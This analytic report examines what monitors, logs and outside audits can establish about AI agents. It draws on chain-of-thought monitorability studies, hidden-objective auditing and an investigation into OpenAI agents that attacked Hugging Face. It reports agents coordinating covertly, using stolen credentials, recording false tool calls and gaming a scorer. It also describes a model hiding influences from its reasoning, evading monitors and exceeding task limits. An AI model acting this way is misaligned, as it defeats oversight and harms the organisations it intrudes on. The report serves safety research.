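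The investigators searched the transcripts using AI agents that ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the intrusion. Sol often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about, and the investigators worry that its summaries make the agents' reasoning look better than it was. When Sol reports an explicit statement about tricking the scorer, people can check it against the transcript. The finding that the agents showed little interest in deceiving people is less certain, because Sol may have overlooked or excused passages that showed such an interest.

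### Measuring what the reasoning reveals

Researchers call how well a monitor can work out what a model is doing, and why, from what the model reveals "monitorability". *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) proposes an easy-to-run test in which a language model grades whether a reader can follow the written reasoning and whether it includes the steps needed to reach the answer. This test can detect reasoning that has become garbled or patchy, but not a clear and complete argument that had nothing to do with the decision.

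In a more direct test, researchers give a model the same problem with and without some influence, such as a hint, and look for a change in its answers. A monitor then reads the model's reasoning and judges whether the influence played a part. *Learning to Be Monitored* (2026) defines the monitor's target as an outcome that occurs with the influence and would not have occurred without it. Whether an outcome fits this definition again depends on what would have happened in a different run, which researchers estimate from repeated trials.

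For those trials, the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) collected 30 responses to each problem with the influence and 30 without. It used separate responses to select the problems on which the influence mattered and to score the monitor. Using the same ones for both would have favoured problems where chance had exaggerated the effect. Beam, the model described in the report, did as well as the comparison model, GLM-5.3-Flash, on one of the tests of this kind and on tests of whether a monitor could identify the steps the model took.

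The usual score, which *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) also uses, is a product:

score = share of influenced cases recognised × share of uninfluenced cases cleared

A monitor that recognises 90% of the influenced cases and clears 80% of the others scores 0.72. One that flags everything scores zero, because it clears nothing. The score is useful for comparing how much two models reveal, but it is a poor guide to whether a company could run the monitor in practice, because it doesn't show how many harmless sessions the monitor wrongly flags. The first monitor would flag a fifth of them, which would overwhelm its reviewers.

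OpenAI's September results are the most worrying so far. The company compared GPT-6 Astra with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and varied what the monitor could see.

| What the monitor saw | Astra's score compared with Sol's |
|---|---|
| Reasoning only | Lower at most lengths of reasoning |
| Actions and final answers only | Higher |
| Reasoning, actions and answers | Lower at most lengths of output |

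Most of the decline came from Astra writing less reasoning, and more often writing none or almost none. When OpenAI compared longer passages of equal length, the gap largely closed in several tests, but it remained in one on health questions and one on destructive actions. In those two tests, the influence changed Astra's answers, but Astra justified them in its reasoning on grounds that seemed independent of the influence. The invoice agent would do the same if it wrote a sensible paragraph about the discount and never mentioned the phone call.

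Astra's better score for actions alone only partly reflects greater openness. On some questions, its final answers acknowledged the influence more openly. But in another test, both models leaked the same confidential figures, and Astra scored better because it hid them more clumsily. OpenAI notes that Astra's intention to hide them was no weaker.

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) plays down the decline somewhat by saying that the findings come largely from tests in which the company told the model to evade its monitors. That is a fair description of the evidence that Astra can evade them, but the comparisons in the table come from a separate set of tests, in which OpenAI did nothing to change what the model revealed.

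OpenAI also says, as reassurance, that Astra misbehaves less than Sol. In a simulation of more than 54,000 of the company's internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour. However, a model can also receive fewer flags because its misbehaviour is harder to recognise. If a monitor caught 80% of Sol's violations but only 60% of Astra's, Astra would receive a quarter fewer flags even if both models misbehaved equally often. Weaker detection alone probably doesn't explain a drop of half, but a company that reports fewer flags should also report how well the monitor works on the new model.

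In simulated hacking exercises, the UK's AI Security Institute examined runs that were especially likely to lead to violations. In all of them, Astra considered the limits of its task in its reasoning, but it often exceeded them. It frequently asked the user for permission, but sometimes went ahead after receiving only automated messages in reply. In some of these cases, its reasoning showed that it had recognised the messages as automated. A monitor that saw only its actions might have concluded that it mistook them for consent. The institute can't yet say how much Astra's frequent suspicion that the exercise was simulated affected its choices.

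### Evidence from inside the model

To produce text, a model's layers compute a huge number of intermediate values, called activations, for every token. If the model acts for a reason it doesn't write down, its activations might still contain signs of that reason. OpenAI lists activation monitoring among the alternatives it is investigating.

A common tool is the probe, a small formula that researchers fit to activations from labelled examples. For the invoice agent, they would collect runs in which it was hiding a mistake and runs in which it wasn't, then look for a pattern in the activations that separates the two groups. But if every run with a hidden mistake also contains an angry supplier, the probe may detect anger instead of concealment. Researchers also need to know the agent's purpose in each example to label it, and in real cases they don't know it.

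Researchers can get round this by giving a model a hidden objective themselves. Marks and colleagues at Anthropic did so in *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025). They used invented documents to teach a model about supposed flaws in reward models, the programs that score a model's answers during training. According to one document, these programs scored recipes higher if they contained chocolate. They then trained the model to exploit the flaws and to avoid admitting it.

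Four teams that didn't know the objective had three days to find it, and three succeeded. The successful teams could study the model's parameters and training data. They questioned the model, searched the data and used a method that breaks activations down into parts people can more easily interpret. The team that failed could only converse with the model. One model and four teams are too few to show much about how often such audits would succeed, and the teams differed in skill as well as access. But access very likely made some difference, since training documents that describe the objective are about the best clue an auditor could have.

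Anthropic later gave the same problem to an AI agent, which identified the objective in 13% of its attempts. Pooling the findings of many attempts raised the rate to 42%. *AuditBench* (2026) extended the approach to 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as a secret political loyalty. An AI investigator did best with tools that helped it ask the model varied questions. Tools for examining a model's internals helped in some cases, but evidence that looked useful on its own often failed to improve the investigator's conclusions. This makes it less certain that access to the internals matters most, at least when an AI does the auditing.

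Objectives that arise in training are likely to be harder to find. These experiments had a definite behaviour to look for, and the researchers could tell the auditors whether they had found it. Nobody set out to teach the July agents their interest in tricking a scorer. OpenAI reports that some of them had trained during a period when an unintended message board and internet access were available, but Wijk and colleagues did not investigate how training had produced the behaviour. An auditor looking for such a tendency beforehand might have had no document that described it, only signs scattered across many ordinary tasks. She would also have had no way to confirm that she had found all of it. *AuditBench* hints at this difficulty, since models that had learned their behaviour from examples were harder to audit than those that had learned it from documents.

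The wholesaler could not do any of this work if it rented its model from an AI company, because it would have neither the parameters nor the training data. It might not see the full chain of thought either. Even specialist testers work under such limits. Apollo Research had three days to test Astra and could read its reasoning on only two of them. It had no access to GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning, so it compared Astra with an older model.

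### How much weight a stated reason can bear

For now, reasoning text is the best widely usable evidence of an agent's purpose. In OpenAI's tests, monitors that could read it did substantially better than monitors that could see only actions. Tools for reading activations have no comparable record in everyday monitoring, and an operator with access to the reasoning can read it without special equipment.

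Some researchers object that an agent's written reasoning may not reflect the computation that produced its action. The health questions on which Astra gave an independent-looking rationale are a good example, but the objection applies much more strongly to reasoning that looks innocent than to reasoning that looks incriminating. Suppose agents reveal an improper purpose in 70 of every 100 cases in which they have one, and the other 30 look innocent. If a new model reveals it in only 30, then 70 look innocent, but an open statement of an improper purpose is still a strong reason to investigate.

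Such a statement isn't conclusive either, because an agent may write down a consideration that has no effect on what it does. Korbak and colleagues suggest changing the reasoning and checking whether the outcome changes. An investigator could remove the invoice agent's sentence about avoiding the phone call and have the agent continue from that point several times. If it waits until Friday in most runs, the sentence affected when it paid. If it still pays on Monday, the sentence may have had no effect, or the discount may have been reason enough.

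Others think reasoning text is useful but only temporarily, and Astra has strengthened their case. When OpenAI stopped the model from writing any reasoning, it could still do many more tasks than earlier models could. As models get better at working without written reasoning, fewer harmful actions will require reasoning that a monitor can read. Fortune (2026) reports that Astra's use of a looped transformer, a design that passes information through the same layers repeatedly before producing text, also alarmed several safety experts. They worried less about Astra itself than about other companies taking the idea further. Daniel Kokotajlo, who runs the AI Futures Project, a forecasting organisation, called for an industry-wide standard on keeping reasoning monitorable.

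A standard might not be enough, because OpenAI doesn't fully understand what went wrong. It also found that Astra can control what it writes in its reasoning much better than earlier models could, which makes that reasoning less trustworthy. The company is fairly confident that it put no significant direct pressure on the reasoning during training, and quite confident that the new design did not cause this change. If it is right, a developer could avoid two of the main dangers that Korbak and colleagues identified and still lose much of what a monitor can learn from the reasoning.

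*A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (2025) sets out what a developer would need to base a formal argument for a model's safety on this kind of monitoring. The developer would have to keep the model's reasoning readable or find a reliable way to translate it, and show that the model can't cause a catastrophe without reasoning in text. Astra's progress on tasks without written reasoning makes the second condition harder to meet. OpenAI says it will not accept a further decline beyond a certain limit unless it finds new ways to show that its models behave well, but it has not said what that limit is.

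## What can be known when an agent acts across many organisations' systems?

An agent that works through other companies' systems leaves part of its history with each of them, and its operator can usually read only one part without requesting access. For example, when an agent makes payments, the AI company that runs the model may have a record of the agent's reasoning but not of the payments, while the bank has a record of only the payments.

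### One payment, four logs

Suppose the wholesaler now keeps its accounts with an online service and rents the model behind its invoice agent from an AI company. A hinge maker emails an invoice for €6,200. The wholesaler's software sends the email to the model provider, the model returns commands, and the software passes them to the accounting service and the bank.

| Party | What its log contains | What its log lacks |
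|---|---|---|
| Wholesaler (deployer) | The instruction, the email, each command and reply, the approvals | What the other systems did after they replied |
| Model provider | The text that entered and left the model, the model version, the customer's account | Whether any command ran, and whether anyone had approved it |
| Accounting service | The bill, the supplier's bank details and each change to them, the login | The reason for a change, and the bank's record of the payment |
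| Bank | The amount, the receiving account, the login, the time | The invoice, and where the account number came from |

None of the four logs shows whether the hinges arrived or who really controls the receiving account. Warehouse staff may know whether the hinges arrived, and the bank that holds the account may know who controls it. Only the wholesaler's log connects the entries in the other three. The agent's own software writes that log, so the finance manager has good reason to want a way of connecting the entries that doesn't depend on that log.

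### Permitted steps, forbidden sequence

To guard against a common fraud, the wholesaler requires somebody to phone any supplier that sends new bank details, on a number the company already has, before the next payment. Tuesday's email contains a new account number. The agent enters it in the accounting service at 10:14 and pays €6,200 into the new account at 10:15, without anyone phoning the supplier.

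The accounting service allows the agent to edit suppliers' details, so its log contains a permitted edit. The bank's log contains a permitted payment, well below the €10,000 limit. The model provider has the text of both commands, but it knows about the phone rule only if the wholesaler included that rule in the agent's instructions. Each company could check every entry against its own permissions and find nothing wrong.

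The violation is a change to account details followed by a payment, with no call in between. Detecting it requires comparing entries from the accounting service and the bank with the wholesaler's call records. The wholesaler could avoid this comparison by sending all payments through the accounting service and having it refuse any payment to a changed account until a person confirms the call. This works only while the agent has no other way to pay.

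### Linking the entries

A clerk can match a few dozen payments a day by amount and time, but to match records across millions of requests, a model provider needs a reference number that all the parties share.

Trace Context, a standard from the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), provides one. The first system in a task generates a random trace identifier of 32 characters and sends it along with every request. Each step also has its own shorter identifier, which the next step records as its parent. With the numbers shortened, Tuesday's records would look like this:

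| Step | Trace | Own identifier | Parent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent starts the task | 4bf9 | a1 | None |
| Accounting service changes the bank details | 4bf9 | b2 | a1 |
| Bank accepts the payment | 4bf9 | c3 | a1 |

Anyone with all three logs can search for 4bf9 and reconstruct the task. OpenTelemetry, an open-source project for recording what programs do, has conventions for AI that give standard names to details such as the agent's identifier, its model and the tool it called. Programs that follow these conventions normally don't record the text of prompts and replies unless somebody turns that setting on. This protects privacy, but an investigator would then lack the email that led to the new account number.

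Engineers developed tracing to find slow or broken services, and it has weaknesses as evidence. Many companies keep only a sample of their traces. If the accounting service keeps one in a hundred, there is a 99% chance that it has no trace of Tuesday's edit. Any sender can also copy or invent a trace identifier, so a match between two logs is a useful lead but not proof. The standard also allows a service at the entrance to a secure network to discard the incoming identifier and start a new trace. This is a sensible precaution for a bank, but it breaks the link between the two traces unless the bank records both identifiers.

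### Whose agent, and on whose authority

A trace identifier shows which task a request belongs to, but not that an AI agent sent it. Chan proposes agent identifiers to show this. In his bank example, the company that runs the agent sends the bank a unique number for the agent, possibly with other information, such as whether the agent meets certain security standards. The bank can then refuse the request or check it more carefully. Chan proposes that the companies that run agents provide the identifiers because they generally have access to all of an agent's inputs and outputs.

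The bank may also need evidence of the agent's authority. A delegated credential provides this in a token, a short piece of signed data that a program presents instead of a password. OAuth, a widely used standard for giving programs limited access, has an extension, RFC 8693, that lets a token identify both a person and the program acting for her. Tuesday's token might contain "for the finance manager; invoice agent acting; payments up to €10,000; expires 18:00". If the bank keeps that information, someone reading its records later can tell the agent's payments from the manager's own.

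The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is working on how to apply such standards to agents. NIST argues that agents need their own identifiers and credentials, bound to the identity of the user or system operating them. It considers this especially important for financial transactions, where nobody should be able to deny an action later.

The work is at an early stage. NIST asked for comments in February 2026 and received around 650 responses, according to Biometric Update's *Traceable evidence will form the basis of AI agents*. In October it published ten design principles, which Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization* summarises. Under these principles, every agent should have its own identity, traceable to whoever launched it, and access that is minimal, temporary and revocable. Its actions should go into a tamper-evident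 log that it cannot change. NIST acknowledges that current standards and technology don't fully meet all ten principles, and it has not yet published its practical guide. For now, the wholesaler and its bank would have to agree between themselves which identifiers to exchange and keep.

### Which came first

If a clerk had phoned the hinge maker on Tuesday, the case would depend on whether the call came before the payment. Suppose the bank logs the payment at 10:15:05 and the phone system logs the call 15 seconds later, at 10:15:20. If the bank's clock could be wrong by 5 seconds and the phone system's by 30, we can't tell from the logs which came first. The logged times would have to be more than 35 seconds apart, because the two errors could add up to that much.

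Messages can establish which event came first when clocks can't. In 1978 the computer scientist Leslie Lamport based a method on the fact that a message must be sent before it can be received. The wholesaler could have the phone system issue an unpredictable reference number after each call and require the agent to include it in the payment order. A payment order with the right number must have come after the call, whatever the clocks show. If no chain of messages connects two events, this method can't establish which came first.

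The problem arises inside single companies too. When Wijk and colleagues investigated OpenAI's agents, the transcripts they received had approximate start and end times but no times for individual actions. OpenAI said it could not reconstruct those times with the time and computing power it had available. The investigators estimated them instead, and warn that their timeline may contain small errors.

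### Where the links break

Shared credentials are a common reason that an action can't be traced to whoever took it. OpenAI had given many of its research agents the same login for the service that supplied software packages, so nobody could tell from the login alone which agent had made a request. The same problem arises on a smaller scale when a person lends an agent her password. According to @IT's *ヒューマン・イン・ザ・ループ万能説崩壊 NISTが提唱するAIエージェント運用のあるべき姿*, NIST warned in August that this makes it hard to establish who performed an action. If the finance manager had lent the agent her bank login, the bank would have logged the hinge payment as hers.

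A stolen credential can lead investigators to the wrong person. In July, OpenAI's agents used exposed credentials belonging to Hugging Face's users. An investigator who linked the logs by login would have attributed some of the agents' actions to those users. Signed tokens are harder to misuse, but someone who steals the secret signing key can forge them. Help Net Security's *NIST and CISA finalize playbook to stop token theft and forgery* (2026) describes an attack in which foreign actors forged tokens with a stolen key and took more than 60,000 emails from one US agency.

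Agents can also hand work to other agents. The invoice agent might pass a foreign payment to an agent at the accounting service, which passes it to a third at a currency broker. Under RFC 8693, a token can list the whole chain, but the broker must base its access decision on the person and the current agent alone. The earlier agents are listed only for information, and the broker might not log them. @IT reports that NIST also points to transaction tokens, which carry details of the authorisation from one service to the next. These still depend on every service in the chain passing them on.

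Some agents will have no identifier. Chan notes that people can run agents on their own or rented computers, where no separate company can attach an identifier or keep a log. He suggests that banks could require a digital signature identifying the agent, and that cloud companies could investigate unusually large uses of computing power. The signature requirement is more useful here, since an agent that pays invoices needs little computing power. But an agent that logs in with a person's password may never be asked for a signature, because the bank takes it for the person.

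### What practitioners told NIST

Rao and colleagues drew on three workshops in April and May 2025 and a review of 87 papers. Two reviewers sorted the statements by theme. The paper reports more than 250 participants in total, but its figures for the three workshops add up to 216. Nobody recorded the sessions, so the quotations come from notes.

One report lists fragmented logging, the difficulty of combining logs from scattered systems, as a barrier to monitoring. Its evidence is three papers and a brief remark from workshops, and it does not measure how often the problem causes an investigation to fail.

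The report is more informative about why organisations share so little. Developers don't know how customers use their models unless a deployer monitors that use and passes the information on. The report cites research that found that no central body receives reports of flaws and that each incident database applies its own criteria. Participants saw few incentives to report incidents, and said that some organisations have reason to withhold information that would be useful to society but unfavourable to themselves. These are opinions from people who work in the field, and they can't show how many incidents go unreported. But they explain why better identifiers would not be enough, since a bank can record every identifier and still refuse to show anyone its log.

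### How two investigations became one

OpenAI's agents had carried out an attack on Hugging Face, but in July 2026 the two companies had no shared identifier. Hugging Face published its account of the intrusion without knowing who was responsible. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the intrusion had affected OpenAI's data. Neither company yet had a reason to compare evidence about the attacker.

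Three days later, OpenAI's staff were investigating an alert in their own systems. They traced some of the activity to an account at another company, which the agents had used to store files. The files that staff had preserved from this account included credentials for Hugging Face. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face, which confirmed that it had already replaced two of them in response to the intrusion. Hugging Face also reported that its investigation had found the same outside account and a hostname, the network name of a computer, belonging to OpenAI's package service.

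The credentials were the weakest of these three links, because two unrelated intruders can obtain the same password. OpenAI took the match to mean only that the companies might be investigating the same incident. The hostname pointed to a particular OpenAI service, and the outside account had now appeared in both investigations. Unrelated intruders are very unlikely to have left all three.

The companies found these links partly by luck. Nobody had created them to connect logs, and the first link would have been lost if OpenAI's staff had deleted the files in the outside account without keeping copies. More dependably, a victim could publish hashes of the stolen credentials for other companies to compare with hashes of credentials in their own records. Long random credentials are practically impossible to recover from their hashes. OpenAI's agents had posted at least one stolen Hugging Face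 credential on their message board, so this kind of search might have revealed the connection on the day Hugging Face published its account.

The combined record from the two investigations was still incomplete. Wijk and colleagues worked mainly from the agents' transcripts and a copy of their message board, which occupied one part of the package service. OpenAI estimates that this part held at least 95% of the unsanctioned messages that agents sent through the service during the period. Agents also exchanged files through an outside service and through datasets on Hugging Face. The investigators' searches of the transcripts suggest that these routes carried a small minority of the communication.

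To test how well the transcripts covered the board, they took 100 random messages from it and searched the transcripts for the action that posted each one. They concluded that the agents in their dataset were responsible for well over 95% of the board's activity. This is good evidence that the transcripts cover the board, but it can't show how much agents communicated elsewhere. They searched for other routes only in the transcripts they had, and OpenAI had selected most of those because the agents used the board. An agent that communicated only by another route could be missing from both datasets.

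### Claims with limits

An operator can still make useful claims about an agent that works across several companies' systems, if each claim names the systems, the period and the kind of action. After comparing the right records, a finance manager might be able to say that when a supplier's account details changed in the company's accounting service in March, the invoice agent's login at the bank made no payment to the new account that month before a call to the supplier. She could not say that the agent did nothing unauthorised in March, because that claim would also cover its emails, its other logins and any system she doesn't know it reached.

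The finance manager can support a broader claim by collecting more logs, but it is often easier to reduce what the agent can reach. In October 2026, the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training*, whose title uses the US government's new term for AI. They advise companies to restrict agents to a list of permitted network addresses where possible, and to send any necessary traffic through a monitored gateway. From the gateway's log, she could at least learn which outside services the agent had contacted directly, and so whom to ask for records. The log would not cover traffic that bypassed the gateway.

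It also matters who makes the claim. OpenAI says that it found no evidence of effects on the company that hosted the outside account, beyond the agents' use of that account. But OpenAI could look for effects mostly from its agents' side. The agents had also taken over an application that a customer was running on the platform of Modal, a cloud company, and Modal itself confirmed that its platform had not been compromised. Modal can examine its own systems, so its statement is better evidence about them, although it has a commercial interest in the answer.

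### Reporting incidents to others

The agencies' practices are voluntary and mainly address organisations that train or test highly capable agents. The agencies recommend that these organisations set up a channel for outsiders to report incidents. Three of the ten practices concern what to do after an incident: coordinating with affected parties, notifying the government and sharing information publicly.

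The agencies' definition of an incident could be hard to apply across organisations. It covers significant actions that break the operator's limits, including unauthorised payments, but only if neither the operator nor an attacker instructed the agent to take them. The payment might therefore count if the agent ignored the phone rule, but it would not if the hinge maker's email was a fraud containing hidden instructions to the agent. The bank can't tell which happened, because it has neither the email nor the agent's reasoning. A reporting system should therefore accept reports of what happened before the cause is known.

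Parnes (2026), in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, objects that the practices neglect the organisations whose systems agents enter. He is an executive at a security company, so he has a commercial interest in the subject. The practices do provide for contact with affected parties, but leave the developer in charge of it. His stronger point is that the log of the system an agent entered is independent evidence. In July, the hostname came from Hugging Face's log.

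MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* describes NIST's plans for more guidance, including work on logs as evidence, information sharing about incidents and common methods for tracing what AI systems do. Participants in a NIST workshop had asked for clear responsibilities among vendors and their partners. Clear responsibilities would help the finance manager, who might now have to ask three companies for records without knowing whether any is obliged to provide them.

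Shared registries could help investigators find out whom to ask about an agent. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan et al., 2025) proposes ways to tie an agent to a person or company that is legally responsible for it, along with systems for reporting incidents. With a registry of these ties, a bank could look up an agent's identifier and call the responsible company within minutes. A registry would have helped much less in July, when the agents were using other people's credentials and had no reason to identify themselves.

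Registries and shared logs both raise a privacy objection. Records of what agents do reveal a great deal about the people they work for, and Chan warns that whoever collects them could sell them or use them for surveillance. He suggests limiting the measures to high-stakes areas, such as finance and law, or recording less detail. It may be enough to know that an agent used a certain tool, without knowing what it sent or received. In the hinge case, such a record would not include the changed account number, but it would identify the accounting service and the bank as the places to look. Those two organisations could hold the details until an investigator had grounds to request them. This would answer much of the privacy objection, but it would slow the investigation.

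Chan's other concern is power. If banks and other important services accept only agents from approved companies, users may have to rely on agents that serve them badly. Limiting the scheme to finance would do little to prevent this, because whoever approves the agents would still decide which of them can pay a bill. Published criteria and a right of appeal would help. Separating registration from approval would also help, because any agent with an identifiable owner could register and each bank would decide which agents to accept.

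## What can an outside audit attest to?

An agent's operator may have to reassure people who will never see the agent's logs, such as an insurer, a bank or a large customer. They have reason to doubt the operator's account, because the operator gains from reassuring them. An outside audit gives them the conclusion of someone who has examined the evidence and has less to gain.

### From a claim to an opinion

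Suppose the wholesaler tightened its rules after the timber payment. The bank now holds any transfer above €10,000 until the finance manager confirms it on her phone, and the accounting service lets the agent pay only invoices that match an order. The following year an insurer asks for evidence that both controls work, so the wholesaler hires an accountant.

She starts from a written claim by the company that the two controls operated as described from January to June. She also needs criteria, which are tests for deciding whether the claim is true. She might count a confirmation only if the bank recorded it before releasing the money, and count an invoice as matched only if the supplier and amount agree with a genuine order. Without criteria, two accountants could read the same records and reach opposite conclusions. The scope is one agent, one bank account, one accounting service and six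 months, and it excludes the agent's emails.

In those months the agent made 40 transfers above €10,000 and 2,000 smaller ones. The accountant checks all 40 confirmations in records she gets directly from the bank. Establishing that an order was genuine takes longer, so she checks a random sample of 60 of the smaller payments. If 5% of the 2,000 had no genuine order, a sample of 60 would miss all of them less than one time in twenty. A clean sample is good evidence that fewer than 5% of the smaller payments had no genuine order. But if only one had no genuine order, the sample would have a 3% chance of including it.

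Under ISAE 3000, the international standard for assurance on matters other than past financial statements, her conclusion can carry reasonable or limited assurance. For reasonable assurance, she gathers enough evidence to make the risk of a wrong conclusion acceptably low, and then states an opinion:

> In our opinion, the two payment controls operated as described, in all material respects, from 1 January to 30 June.

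For limited assurance, the auditor does less work than for reasonable assurance and accepts a higher risk of being wrong. She then reports only that nothing has come to her attention to make her believe that the controls failed. This can sound more reassuring than it is, because an auditor who checks less is more likely to miss a failure, so the insurer has to read the list of what she did.

Neither level provides certainty. Auditors test selectively and use judgement, controls can fail without leaving a trace, and most evidence supports a conclusion without proving it. The words "in all material respects" also allow for failures too small to affect the insurer's decision.

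The insurer might prefer a different opinion:

> In our opinion, the agent took no covert action from 1 January to 30 June.

No accountant could support a claim that the agent never acted covertly, because the claim covers every system the agent might have reached. It would be false if there were a single exception, which the accountant's sample would probably miss. Limited assurance doesn't solve the problem, because under ISAE 3000 she should still accept an engagement only if she has suitable criteria and expects to obtain the evidence she needs.

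### What financial audits miss

Financial auditors have long faced people who hide what they do. Under ISA 240, the international standard on fraud in audits of financial statements, an auditor must seek reasonable assurance that the statements contain no material misstatement, whether from fraud or error. ISA 240 also states that even a properly planned and performed audit may miss some material misstatements. The risk is higher for fraud than for error, because people who commit fraud may forge documents, leave transactions out of the books or lie to the auditor. Collusion raises the risk further, since several people can supply false evidence that seems to agree.

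*Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026), from the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE), covers 2,402 frauds by people against their own employers. ACFE members investigated these cases between January 2024 and September 2025. In 89% of them, the fraud was covert, meaning that someone tried to conceal it. The frauds typically lasted 12 months before anyone detected them.

| How the fraud came to light | Share of cases | Median time before detection |
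|---|---|---|
| Tip | 43% | 12 months |
| Internal audit | 15% | 12 months |
| Management review | 13% | 12 months |
| Automated monitoring of transactions or data | 3% | 7 months |
| External audit | 2% | 18 months |

The 2% for external audit does not mean that auditors find one fraud in fifty. An outside auditor usually arrives once a year, when a colleague or manager may already have noticed the fraud. The auditor also looks for misstatements large enough to matter to readers of the accounts, and the median loss in these cases, $104,000, would be immaterial at a large company. Still, a clean audit does not prove that nobody is stealing from the business.

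Automated monitoring found frauds sooner, but that may be because it catches the kinds that show up early in the data. Frauds by three or more people caused a median loss of $324,000, against $55,000 for a lone perpetrator, yet both lasted a median of 12 months. The equal durations don't refute ISA 240's warning that collusion can make fraud harder to detect, because the data include only discovered frauds, not those that colluders hid successfully.

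Agents differ from human fraudsters in several ways, most of which make a covert agent harder to catch. More than half of the tips in ACFE's cases came from fellow employees. An agent's closest colleagues may be other agents, which may be poor informants. Wijk and colleagues found that over 90% of the 533 agents active on the unsanctioned message board during the attack on Hugging Face quickly joined in. Customers and suppliers, who provided about a third of the tips in ACFE's cases, could still report an agent. ACFE also found that 84% of fraudsters showed at least one behavioural warning sign, such as refusing to take holidays or being unusually close to a supplier, but few of these signs have an equivalent in software.

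A typical fraud continues for months with the same person in the same job, so a yearly examination has a fair chance of overlapping with it. A yearly examination is less likely to overlap with an incident as short as the Hugging Face intrusion, which lasted about two and a half days. An operator may also replace the model behind its agent several times a year, and an opinion about the old model's behaviour may not hold for the new one.

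An auditor can examine an agent in ways she can't examine a human bookkeeper. She can run a copy of it on the same invoices a hundred times, and she may be able to read the reasoning it wrote before each payment. Both require access to the model and its transcripts, which the developer controls.

### Six days at OpenAI

The August 2026 investigation by METR and Redwood Research shows what outsiders can establish on a developer's terms. On 28 July, METR published its view of what such an investigation needs. It expected a full investigation to take weeks or months, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. On 29 July, METR agreed terms with OpenAI for a much smaller one.

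| What METR thought a thorough investigation needs | What the investigators had |
|---|---|
| The ability to run every model involved | GPT-5.6 Sol, but not the internal model behind about 95% of the agents in the attack |
| Complete transcripts, or the environments to reconstruct events | About 1,300 transcripts with the agents' original reasoning, most of them missing a small part |
| Interviews with staff | Conversations in some depth with nine researchers |
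| Searches of the training data | Nothing, because the origins of the behaviour in training were out of scope |

OpenAI set the review period, 26 June to 13 July. This left out the message boards that agents had used in training since May, and the intrusion into OpenAI's own systems that continued after 13 July. OpenAI and METR agreed on seven questions, including which models took part, what they did, how they reasoned and whether they concealed anything. Six resembled questions in METR's own proposal. OpenAI asked for the seventh, whether the nature of the test had contributed to the misbehaviour. This question was the most likely to yield an excuse, but it was fair and the answer was useful. The test's developers estimate that 30–40% of its target programs could not be attacked in the permitted way, which pushed agents towards cheating.

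The investigation excluded several matters that a customer or regulator would care about: whether the incident was part of a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances, how well OpenAI's safeguards worked, how far the security breach extended, and whether the planned remedies would help.

The arrangement resembled what accountants call agreed-upon procedures, in which the client and the practitioner agree on what she will examine, and she reports her findings without giving assurance. It was not an audit in the sense of ISAE 3000, because OpenAI had made no claim for the investigators to test.

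The quality of the evidence depended heavily on OpenAI's cooperation, because the investigators could not search its infrastructure themselves and could only ask for data. The first visit was planned to last two days, from 29 to 31 July. For that visit and a second on 5 and 6 August, they had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had found by searching for signs of intrusion. This sample was suitable for studying the attack but provided little evidence about the other agents on the message board. After the investigators pointed out the gap, OpenAI invited them back on 15 and 16 August and supplied 1,196 transcripts, some of which they already had, from a simple search for any agent that had used the board. They revised their report substantially after each return visit. If they had published after the planned two days, their account would have been less reliable, and readers might not have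 known.

The investigators then had more text than three people could read, since many transcripts ran to millions of tokens. They gave most of the reading to agents based on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack. The agents produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, and the investigators had to trust much of it. They caught several errors late and expect that others remain. They saw no sign that Sol lied, but were not confident that they would have noticed if it had.

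The investigators used a model from the agent's own developer to summarise the transcripts, whereas a financial auditor would not normally let a suspect's colleague summarise the evidence. They judge that the work would have been impossible in the time available without AI, since they could have read only a tiny part of the transcripts themselves. If the developer allowed it, they could partly address the problem by giving a random sample of the same transcripts to another company's model and comparing the results.

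These limits weaken some conclusions much more than others. Wijk and colleagues could establish that about 1,200 agents communicated without permission and that about 700 of them joined the attack, because the messages and transcripts confirm each other. They also had examples showing that agents recorded false tool calls. Their negative findings, such as finding that no agent managed to alter old records, depend on how well Sol searched and on what OpenAI supplied. OpenAI attested that it had removed nothing from the transcripts. The investigators noticed no sign of removal, but they could not check this against the source systems.

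### The terms, and whether to accept them

OpenAI could redact any non-public information from the published report. In return, the investigators could describe the general scope and terms of their work, and they stated at the top of the report whether OpenAI had removed anything important without an agreed description. They reported no such removals beyond those noted in the text. For example, OpenAI withheld some information about how the internal model was trained. It also limited the public version to thirty verbatim excerpts of the agents' reasoning, compared with more than a hundred in the private version. OpenAI also commented on emphasis and tone, and the investigators made changes in response.

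The power to redact is less dangerous when readers know it has been used. By that measure, these terms were better than those of an earlier engagement. When METR (2025) reviewed OpenAI's safety tests for an openly released model, a nondisclosure agreement required METR to submit its account to OpenAI for review and approval.

Critics objected that an investigation on these terms was not independent, because OpenAI had chosen the dates, could edit the result and could decline to invite the investigators next time. Some argued that OpenAI got credit for outside scrutiny while submitting to little of it, and wanted something closer to an air accident inquiry, with access the company can't refuse. One critic thought the investigators should have withdrawn publicly once they saw that the agents had begun coordinating before the main period they were studying.

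METR's work depends on good relations with AI companies. Wijk and colleagues acknowledge that they were conscious of the risk of discouraging developers from inviting outsiders after future incidents, and that this influenced their decisions during drafting, editing and redaction, although they stand by their conclusions. They also thought it valuable for outsiders to be involved while the company was still investigating, and hoped to set a precedent.

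Accepting the terms was probably right. If the investigators had refused, the public would have had only OpenAI's account, and they did publish findings unfavourable to OpenAI, including the false entries in its transcripts. But the critics are right that the report can't support a general claim about OpenAI's safety. A developer that knows investigators fear losing access can get milder wording without asking for it. Readers can't measure that effect because the report doesn't show what the investigators softened or left out.

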